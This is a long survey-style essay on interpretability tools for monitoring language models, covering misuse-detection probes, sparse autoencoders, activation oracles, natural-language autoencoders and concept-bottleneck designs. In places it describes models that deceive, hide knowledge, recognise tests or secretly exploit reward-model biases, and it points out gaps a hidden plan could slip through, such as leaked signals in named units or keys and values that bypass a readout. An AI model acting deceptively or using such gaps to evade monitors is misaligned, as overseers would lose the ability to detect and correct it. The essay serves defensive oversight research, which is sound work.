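Companies that use probes in production mostly use them to detect misuse, meaning harmful requests from users or harmful help from the model. Misuse is easier to detect than a hidden goal because people or language models can label the examples by reading the text. Production systems also show how a monitor performs when false alarms have serious consequences.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts. The test data differed from the training data in every category.

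A linear probe that averaged its readings over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. Averaging dilutes the signal in long prompts, so a 100-token request that raises the reading by 10 at each of its tokens raises the average over 900,000 tokens by only about 0.001.

Taking the highest reading instead can produce too many false alarms. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of being flagged. One probe that used the highest reading flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that averages readings within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts.

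The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when asked to classify the same prompts. When a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than with either method alone. This work informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, using synthetic conversations that another classifier had scored. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the model's safeguards. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded.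 The model itself also refused some requests, so 1.4% is not the share of harmful answers that the probe missed.

Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse. If the middle layers held all the relevant evidence in one easily read place, the other layers should have added little. Those other layers may provide independent readings of the same feature, or features that are easier to read at other depths.

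The full system uses the probe to screen all conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and combines the two scores. During a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, fewer than one in 100 of those the probe had sent. The combination worked well partly because the probe's errors were less similar to the classifier's than two separate classifiers' errors were to each other. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the system.

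*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these systems, built at the AI company Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation and scores every token. It has about 350,000 trainable weights, while the model it reads, Beam, has 501 billion parameters. The training data contained more than a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation.

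The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks while flagging 5.4% of harmless conversations. A text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7% when calibrated to the same target. On real coding sessions, the probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of cases. On an outside benchmark, it detected 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. Text monitors did better than the probe on that benchmark when measured only at low false-alarm rates.

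| System | Layers | Training data | Detection and false alarms | Performance in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probe (Kramár and colleagues) | One middle layer | Short prompts and multi-turn conversations | Catches 91% of short attacks; flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | Catches 97% of attacks in long prompts and 58% of attacks rewritten as stories |
| Claude probe (Cunningham and colleagues) | All layers | Synthetic conversations scored by a classifier | About 1.4% of attacks succeed; flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations | More false alarms than a separate classifier on harmless scientific requests |
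| Beam probe (Alfano and colleagues) | Selected layers | Over a million labelled chunks | Catches 93.1% of harmful chunks; flags 5.4% of harmless conversations | Catches 78.7% of outside requests; flags 5.7% of harmless ones |

These results may be hard to match when detecting hidden goals. Alfano and colleagues found that detection was still improving at a million labelled chunks, and nobody has a million verified examples of models secretly pursuing their own goals. Al Zami and colleagues cite work showing that models fine-tuned to lie often do not hold the belief they supposedly deny, so some of the examples they produce may not be lies. On models whose beliefs the researchers had verified, activation detectors did much worse, while a monitor that read the model's written reasoning still did well.

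Optimizing a model against a monitor can also weaken the signal that the monitor relies on.

### What a probe's success proves

A probe can score well without detecting the property it is meant to detect. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, called a control task. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its success may come from memorizing each word's label. The gap between the two scores is therefore more informative than the score on the real labels alone.

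Probes can also be compared with random directions. On the Liars' Bench denials of knowledge, 2.5% of random directions had an AUROC above 0.926. A random direction in d dimensions typically captures about 1/√d of the gap between the two groups' averages and the same fraction of the spread within the groups, so the number of dimensions cancels out of the ratio of gap to spread. If the spread covers many directions, a score of 0.926 at this percentile means the gap is about as large as the total spread. When two sets of responses differ this much, many unrelated directions will separate them.

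In this dataset, much of the difference between lies and honest answers was in the wording. Llama denied knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies, while most of its honest answers claimed knowledge. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. One of the role-based directions flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials. Other probes have similar problems. In *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a probe for high-stakes situations flagged a message about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit.

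Al Zami and colleagues controlled for wording by comparing only replies that read "I do not know the answer," some of which were lies and the rest true. On Llama, the main role-based directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions (0.733).

The researchers then built a direction for knowledge itself. They paired 60 questions that the model could answer with 60 that nobody could answer, and followed both sets with the same denials. This direction reached 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, above the range of random directions. It was only slightly above that range on Qwen and within it on Gemma, where there were just 34 lies. Even the Llama and Mistral results are not conclusive, because the true and false denials answered different questions and the direction may partly detect the topic.

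Al Zami and colleagues ran a stricter test, using a version of Llama fine-tuned to know a user's gender and deny knowing it. They had this model and the original Llama process the same transcripts. The knowledge direction scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned model and 0.629 in the original. Since the text was identical, the difference must come from the models' activations. But random directions reached 0.824 in the fine-tuned model, and the test failed on Mistral.

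Oldfield, Im and colleagues (*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, 2026) asked how much a monitor gains from the activations that produced an answer. In one task, four models judged moral disputes after a user hinted at the answer, and the monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's choice. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that could read the stored activations of the whole conversation, so it was much more flexible than a linear probe. In a preliminary test, it could detect whether researchers had added or subtracted a random vector, which was impossible to tell from the text.

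Monitors using the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on activations from a second run, in which the model read the same conversation in a different format or with a different system prompt. Across their experiments, the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. Most of what the monitors detected was therefore available to the same model when it read the conversation again. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, which is when a second reading is least likely to reproduce the original decision.

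Information that a probe can detect does not necessarily affect the model's behaviour. The probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.971 on a separate set of lies by Llama, but steering along its direction had no clear effect on whether the model disclosed unfavourable facts. Steering along the role-based directions had a large effect.

A monitor can detect a behaviour using information that the model itself doesn't use, as long as that information stays correlated with the behaviour. In a new setting, the correlation can disappear while the behaviour stays the same. Passing an intervention test reduces this risk but does not remove it. The role-based directions changed Llama's behaviour but still could not reliably distinguish a false denial from a true one with the same wording.

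## Can mixed features be separated or put into words afterwards?

A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, and nobody has many verified examples of hidden goals. Two kinds of tools are designed to work without such labels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split activations into separate features, and newer methods describe an activation in ordinary sentences. If either worked well enough, overlap between features would matter much less, because the tool could recover the individual features despite it.

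### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, often tens of thousands of them:

z = ReLU(Ex + b).

The decoder multiplies each strength zᵢ by a learned direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds the results to a fixed offset c:

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to minimize

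‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

averaged over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each activation with only a few. Without that charge, a list longer than the activation could reproduce it perfectly in endlessly many ways, and the learned directions would mean nothing. Some versions drop the charge and keep only the k largest strengths instead. Researchers then look at the texts on which each feature is most active and give it a label.

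The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature of strength s is present, the estimate z that minimizes (s − z)² + λz is s − λ/2, or zero when s is below λ/2. Weak features are therefore left out of the description, even if they matter a great deal to an overseer.

Rare features are at a disadvantage too, because they add little to the variance. Learning a feature of strength 1 that is active on 2% of tokens lowers the average error twice as much as learning one of strength 10 that is active on one token in 10,000. An autoencoder with limited capacity therefore learns the common feature first.

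Mixed features can therefore be recovered only if they are directions, only a few are active at once, and the training data contains them often enough and in varied combinations. The directions must also be far enough apart for the encoder to separate them. The encoder computes each feature from one weighted sum and a threshold, so it is subject to the same interference as a linear probe.

### Features can be recovered in principle

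Superposition does not make features unrecoverable in general, as Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves. The theorem concerns a function that adds up separate responses to n directions in d dimensions, where n may be much larger than d:

f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x).

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, and σᵢ describes how the output responds to it. A researcher who can feed in any x and observe the output with very small error can recover the directions (up to sign) and the responses. The number of queries grows only polynomially with n, d and the required accuracy. Recovery requires that any two directions differ by some minimum angle and that each response have a limited slope. Even then, the researcher can find only directions with nonlinear responses.

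If a function f adds linear responses to two directions, no experiment on f can recover those directions. For example, f(x) = 2(v₁ · x) + 3(v₂ · x) equals (2v₁ + 3v₂) · x, which is a response to a single direction. A bend or a threshold in each response removes this ambiguity.

The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which represents f as a sum of waves. A function that varies along only one direction consists of waves along that direction, so the transform of f is concentrated on n lines through the origin. The algorithm measures how much of the transform lies in each large region, discards the regions that contain almost none of it, and subdivides the rest until it has located the lines.

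SAEs have less information, since they learn from the activations that ordinary text produces, without testing how later layers respond. Liu cites results suggesting that no efficient algorithm can solve the general problem from random samples, so being able to choose x matters a great deal.

Even with that freedom, an overseer would still have to work out which features are active in a given activation, because the algorithm finds only the directions that later computation responds to. Interference affects that step as before. The directions may also differ from the concepts a person has in mind. Suppose a later layer computes ReLU(v₁ · x + v₂ · x − 1.5), which is positive only when two features of strength 1 are both present. In Liu's terms this is one response along v₁ + v₂, so the algorithm would return that sum rather than v₁ and v₂ separately. Nobody has shown, either, that the many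 remaining layers of a language model come close to a sum of separate responses.

### What autoencoders leave out and mix up

SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, and losing that part makes the model's predictions worse. To measure this, researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that doing this at a single layer usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often obscured the damage by reporting the loss (the average prediction error) on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but undoes far more training. Delisle and Tan showed that massive activations can also make the reconstruction look better than it is.

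The learned features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small SAE might learn one feature for deception, while a larger one might split it into separate features for fraud, bluffing at cards and lying to a friend. This splitting makes a monitor harder to build, because the developer has to find all these features.

Absorption is more dangerous. Suppose "deception" and "invoice" have perpendicular directions, and a text about a forged invoice activates both at strength 1. Using both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single learned direction halfway between them, at strength √2, reproduces the same activation exactly with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "forged invoice" feature that also represents the deception, and the general "deception" feature stays at zero on those texts. A monitor that used the general feature would seem reliable on most examples but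 miss every forged invoice.

SAE features did not reliably improve probes in 2025 comparisons. Researchers had hoped they would, because choosing among a few meaningful features should take fewer labels than weighing thousands of raw numbers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features recognized harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts less reliably than ordinary linear probes did. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than 100 datasets, including some with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for SAEs.

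One reason, suggested by the formula for x̂, is that a weighted sum of feature strengths can reproduce any linear probe on the reconstruction but leaves out the residue x − x̂, while an ordinary probe can use both. Neel Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that by the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it could measure progress.

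### A return to neurons

Some researchers now question whether separating features requires a second network, such as an SAE. A neuron is a single number inside a feedforward block. The block multiplies this number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. SAEs became popular partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

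In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata blames much of that impression on flawed architectures and weak tools. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what qualifies as "one thing".

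Even if the neurons were clean, the residual stream could still have superposition. A feedforward block usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the vectors they write to the stream must overlap. But a monitor could read the neurons directly, before their contributions mix.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this in open models. They chose neurons based on what activated them and what they added to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons may be the only detector available for a goal with no labelled examples, but these tests do not show how well they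 would detect a goal that the model conceals.

### Asking questions about an activation

An SAE feature or a neuron still needs interpretation, and a list of active features doesn't show how those features relate. Activation oracles avoid both problems. They are language models that receive an activation in their prompt, in place of a word, and answer questions about it, such as which language the text is in or whether the model under study represents its situation as a test.

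Developers train oracles on cases with known answers. They might take activations from a conversation in which an earlier instruction set the assistant's topic, then ask about that topic. This limits training to properties someone can already verify. An oracle asked about secret intentions therefore has to generalize from much more ordinary questions.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles at Anthropic. Rewording a question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points. The oracles also gave confident false answers. One oracle, asked about an activation from a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. An oracle asked whether a model is planning to deceive can also produce a plausible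 answer from the question alone. The researchers used a simple training recipe with one narrow dataset, and better-trained oracles may do better.

### A bottleneck made of words

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has no question to answer. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbalizer, and ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor, to reduce

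‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

The structure is the same as an SAE's, except that a paragraph of text replaces the list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1 so that a few massive activations cannot dominate the error. They start training both copies on text summaries written by Claude, after which the pair explains 30–40% of the variance. The finished versions explain 60–80%.

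Here the bottleneck is deliberate. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, and it has to hold whatever the reconstructor needs. A rough calculation shows what this implies about the activations. Suppose readable text carries about 4 bits per token, or 2,000 bits in all. If the activations of Gemma-3-27B followed a bell curve spread evenly over all 5,376 dimensions, no description of that size could explain more than

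1 − 2^(−2 × 2,000 / 5,376) ≈ 40%

of the variance. The NLA for this model reached 71%, so the activations must have some structure that makes them easier to describe. Low effective rank would be enough, but so would a sparse code. Naming which 100 features out of a million are active takes about 1,470 bits, even if the million directions fill the whole layer.

Anyone can read an NLA's description, and a sentence can express who is deceiving whom, which the J-lens's list of words cannot. Because nobody has to ask a question, a description can also reveal something that nobody thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in other languages. In all five transcripts examined, each with a different language, the NLA showed that the model represented the user's supposed native language long before it replied. The researchers suspected faulty training data,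 and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

The losses are harder to see. The missing 20–40% of the variance could contain a rare feature for deceptive intent, and because such a feature contributes so little variance, leaving it out barely increases the verbalizer's reconstruction error. Some content may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with an implanted backdoor, which may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

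The objective also does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs gradually began producing garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers checked the finished versions for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

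Describing every activation in words would take too much computation. At about 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript would require 5 million tokens of output, whereas a linear probe needs only one weighted sum per activation.

### Tests against known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they knew what the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the text. Scores generally rose over training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 version went from 83% to 86%. The tests show that the descriptions carry information, but a language model that only read the text would probably also do well on all five, so the tests don't show that the descriptions add anything to a text monitor.

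Editing a description gives stronger evidence. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, the NLA's description suggested that the model had planned to end on "rabbit" before starting the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

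In another test, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered the model in the same way, odd answers became much more common. The edit named no odd number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward and not just which word it was about to say. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

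### Invented content

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a substantial rate of false claims in the descriptions. They had another model extract checkable claims about the input text and judge each one. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

Most errors were close to the truth. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a well-known chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were correct more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

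All of these checks concern claims about the text, which an overseer can verify by reading it. The valuable claims are about what the model intends, and the overseer has no text to check those against. Repetition might be weaker evidence for these claims, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake several times.

The researchers therefore checked whether the descriptions change when they should. They examined 50 tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the share of test-aware transcripts, and steering the model towards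 or away from test awareness changed it in the expected direction.

The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, which is too wide for planning a monitor. In the blackmail scenario, the method flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's text did, partly because the 50 tokens it described rarely included the sentence in which the model mentioned the test. Even descriptions of tokens next to that sentence did not reflect it.

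NLAs had their clearest success in an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5. Like the chocolate-adding model in the J-lens audits, this model secretly exploited supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training. It had learned of these biases from false documents. An AI agent that could only talk to the model and use an NLA was able to discover this behavior. Adding an SAE did not reliably help in any setup, because its features covered individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

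The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the false documents. When it mentions reward-model biases, it may be reading them from the activation, or the activation may only have triggered information stored in its weights. Either could help an overseer find out whether a model has hidden knowledge, but only the first would show that the model was representing the biases at that moment. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

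### Reading outside the J-space

An independent experiment from July 2026, published only as a forum post, used an NLA to look for concepts that the J-lens misses. It added concepts such as "elephants" and "secrecy" to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 53 of 80. It split each concept vector into a part inside the lens's 2,000 strongest directions and a remainder, and rescaled both to the same length. When asked what it noticed, the model named the concept 80% of the time for the first part and never for the remainder. The NLA named the concept every time for both parts.

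On neutral text, the remainder still made the concept's word far more likely, even though the model did not report the concept. In another test, each activation combined the first part of one concept with the remainder of another. The model named a concept in only 3 of 12 trials, always the one from the first part, while the NLA found both every time.

If this holds up, a monitor that reads only the J-space would miss content that affects the model and that another tool can recover. But it is doubtful that the experiment cleanly separated the J-space from everything else. The J-space consists of sums of a few J-lens vectors, whereas the experiment's 2,000 fixed directions form an ordinary subspace with about a quarter of the layer's 8,192 dimensions. A random vector would have 24% of its squared length in that subspace, and the concept vectors had about 30%, so they were only slightly concentrated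 there. The part of the concept vectors outside the subspace also made the model more likely to produce the concept's word, which suggests that this part still contained some of what the J-lens measures.

The number 2,000 was chosen after seeing results, and the clearest contrast appeared only after a search over many ranks. With 200 directions and 16 concepts, the pattern reversed, and the model named the remainder about half the time and never named the first part. The original lens adds further uncertainty because noisy gradients from some positions corrupt its average. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports this problem and presents an improved version.

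The injected concepts were also strong, simple and artificial. At a strength where the concept made up only a minor part of the activation, the NLA named it 46% of the time, with no false alarms when nothing was injected. In a preliminary test on a natural task, tracking line length, the NLA never gave the character count that the J-lens showed. The J-lens can evidently also miss things that the NLA finds.

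### Useful, but not a primary defence

Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that translating activations into text is proving tractable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations in production, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

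Methods for separating mixed features or putting them into words are increasingly needed because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models compute. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

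## What changes when the bottleneck is built into the network?

Compression valleys form in ordinary models without anyone planning them, but a developer can instead decide in advance where a network is narrow or what its units should represent. These designs give an overseer more to rely on, although in most of them information can still bypass the bottleneck or pass through it in units with misleading labels.

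### Narrow layers and the paths around them

Wu and colleagues first trained 500-million-parameter models that widened with depth, narrowed with depth, were widest in the middle or were narrowest in the middle. They had initially leaned towards a wide middle, because researchers often associate the middle layers with meaning, but the models with a narrow middle had the lowest loss. They then fixed the narrowest layer at 75% of the model's depth, with 30% of the base width. With this design, they trained models of four sizes from 200 million to 2 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model that uses about 1 billion parameters at a time. All five had a lower loss than constant-width models with the same number of parameters. At 2 billion parameters, the loss was 2.726, compared with 2.751 for the constant-width model.

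The narrowed models also need less computation. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so two layers of widths 1 and 7 have as many parameters as two layers of width 5, but their average width is 4. At equal parameter counts, narrowing saved 2.5% to 4.6% of training computation. Based on curves fitted to the results, a narrowed model would need an estimated 22% less computation to match the loss of the 2-billion-parameter constant-width model.

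The outer layers have to be wider than the base width of 1,600 to keep the total number of parameters the same. Wu and colleagues' width formula gives roughly 3,000 coordinates in the outermost layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and 480 in the narrowest. The residual stream keeps all 3,000 throughout, but a layer of width n reads and writes only the first n. The rest keep their values until a later layer is wide enough to use them. By this formula, the 2,000th coordinate doesn't change from about layer 7 to layer 38 of 40.

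A monitor that read only the 480 coordinates at the narrowest layer would therefore cover about 16% of the stream. It would miss anything that the first few layers stored for the last few. It could also miss results from the middle of the network, because layer 20 works on about 900 coordinates and those beyond the 480th skip the narrowest layer.

The bypass restricts where a plan can be. No layer can write to a coordinate outside its width, so a plan that takes 20 layers to compute cannot be in coordinates frozen since layer 7. A monitor could also read each frozen coordinate just once, at the last layer that wrote to it.

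Removing the bypass reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it. In a 500-million-parameter version, Wu and colleagues discarded the unused coordinates and put zeros in their place in the later layers, so each token's activation had to pass through the narrow part. The loss was 3.124, compared with 3.099 with the bypass and 3.138 at constant width. This was the best of several configurations, but it suggests that a network can have a real bottleneck at each token and still predict text slightly better than an ordinary one. Attention still carries information from token to token around the narrow layer.

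### What this might mean for a monitor

Wu and colleagues compared the activations of the 2-billion-parameter narrow and constant-width models in three ways. They did not train probes or test monitors, but we can infer some consequences for oversight from these comparisons.

The narrowed model's higher entropy in the middle layers counts against the idea that a bottleneck concentrates a model's content in a few directions. But this measurement covers the whole stream, including the coordinates that bypass each layer, so it does not show how crowded the narrow part is. Massive activations lower entropy, so the narrowed model probably also has weaker ones, which would help tools such as sparse autoencoders.

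In the narrowed model, more feedforward neurons are active per token at every threshold tested, and activity is spread more evenly across the neurons. This supports the argument that compression makes features harder to tell apart. If more active neurons mean more active features, interference rises both because more features are active and because they share fewer dimensions. With 100 active features in random directions, narrowing a layer from 1,600 to 480 dimensions would by itself raise a simple readout's error rate from about 2% to 14%. The bypass may offset some of this, since features stored outside the narrow part do not interfere with those inside it.

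Results from the logit lens mildly favour easier oversight. In the narrowed model, the lens assigns the correct next token a higher probability through much of the network, and its predictions change more gradually across the middle layers. A readout fitted at one layer might therefore keep working at neighbouring ones. But a text monitor will see the next token anyway, and a hidden step or goal may behave differently.

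Researchers could use pairs of models like these to run a controlled test that studies of ordinary models cannot provide. Both versions learn from the same data, and Wu and colleagues have released their code, so a researcher could train the same probes on both at the same relative depths. The comparison would not completely isolate the effect of width, because the narrowed model also has wider outer layers and predicts text slightly better.

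### Giving the units names

A narrow layer is not necessarily readable, because ordinary training doesn't specify what its coordinates should mean. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, assign each coordinate a concept from a fixed list. The network first estimates how strongly each concept is present in the input, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone, often by a weighted sum. A model that sorts film reviews might have coordinates for "praises the acting" and "finds the plot dull". Training requires a label for each concept as well as for the answer.

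Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built a concept bottleneck into language models that classify text. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, 208 for film reviews and 476 for encyclopedia entries. They used a separate model to score how similar each text was to each concept, then trained one unit per concept to follow those scores. A final layer, trained to rely on few concepts, then chose the class. On four datasets, accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and slightly higher on two.

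That accuracy depends on a step that may make the units track their named concepts less accurately. Before training the units, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the text. A favourable review that calls the plot dull would therefore be scored as if it didn't contain that complaint. The step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, but it also trains each unit to respond to the text's class, not only to its own concept. A monitor built this way could learn not to register deception in any text labelled "safe".

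Writing text needs far more concepts than sorting it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It writes by filling in masked words, one block of text at a time. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Between the last layer and the output, a module replaces each activation h with

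h̄ = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

The named part is a sum of one learned direction per concept, each multiplied by the concept's estimated strength. The unnamed part has the same form, but the model learns these concepts itself. The residual is the rest of h. The output matrix is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. An overseer can see how much "medicine" or "formal tone" contributed to a token's score, and can add or subtract a concept's direction to change what the model writes.

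This module is a bottleneck in a different sense from a narrow layer. Judging by the size of the module, the model has fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so the 33,000 named directions must overlap. Madsen and colleagues argue that the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned direction. But the module still has to estimate from h which concepts are present, much as 33,000 probes trained with the model would, and interference can distort those estimates. The advantage over ordinary probes is that the output depends on the estimates.

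It is hard to isolate how much the module reduces performance. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. Comparisons of smaller models with and without the module suggest that the reduction does not grow with scale. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and about 4% of Steerling-8B. Curves fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

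In the headline interpretability figure, concepts rather than the residual account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score. This includes unnamed concepts, so the figure would be the same if named concepts supplied 80% and unnamed ones 7.6%, or the reverse. A hidden goal has no label and could easily end up among the unnamed concepts. The labels also describe what a text contains. A model that has learned the concept "deception" from these labels can recognize it in a story about a fraudster, but the model's own undisclosed intention would not appear in the text for anyone to label.

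The module also comes after the last layer, so it shows what contributes to the current words but not how the earlier layers arrived at them. When the model starts a new block, it uses stored keys and values that the earlier layers computed for previous blocks. A plan could be carried from block to block in these keys and values without going through the module. It would go through the module only when it affected a word, and perhaps only as an ordinary concept such as "accounting".

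### Leakage through named units

Even a unit with the right name can carry information that the name does not suggest. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage for a concept C, the model's estimate Ĉ and the answer Y as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

which means that the estimate reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. An estimate can also leak information about other concepts.

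Leakage is possible because an estimate is usually a number on a continuous scale. Suppose a unit named "urgent" takes the value 0.8 for an urgent request, and 0.9 for an urgent request that no human will check. An overseer who treats anything above 0.5 as "urgent" sees no difference, but later layers can use the difference to tell whether a human will check. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that predicts whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young". Leakage does not make the model less accurate, so ordinary tests do not reveal it. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

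The usual training objective does nothing to prevent leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that it requires a unit to contain its concept but not to exclude anything else. In principle, one unit could encode the whole input and still satisfy the requirement. They propose adding a penalty on

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ),

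the information that unit Zⱼ contains about the input X beyond its concept Cⱼ.

They tested the penalty on image classifiers. They left some properties that help with the task off each dataset's concept list, then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the units removed beyond what the listed concepts explained. The penalized model in the table has the strongest penalty they tried.

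| Dataset | Leakage without concept training | Leakage in a concept bottleneck | Leakage with the penalty | Accuracy of the concept bottleneck | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
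| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

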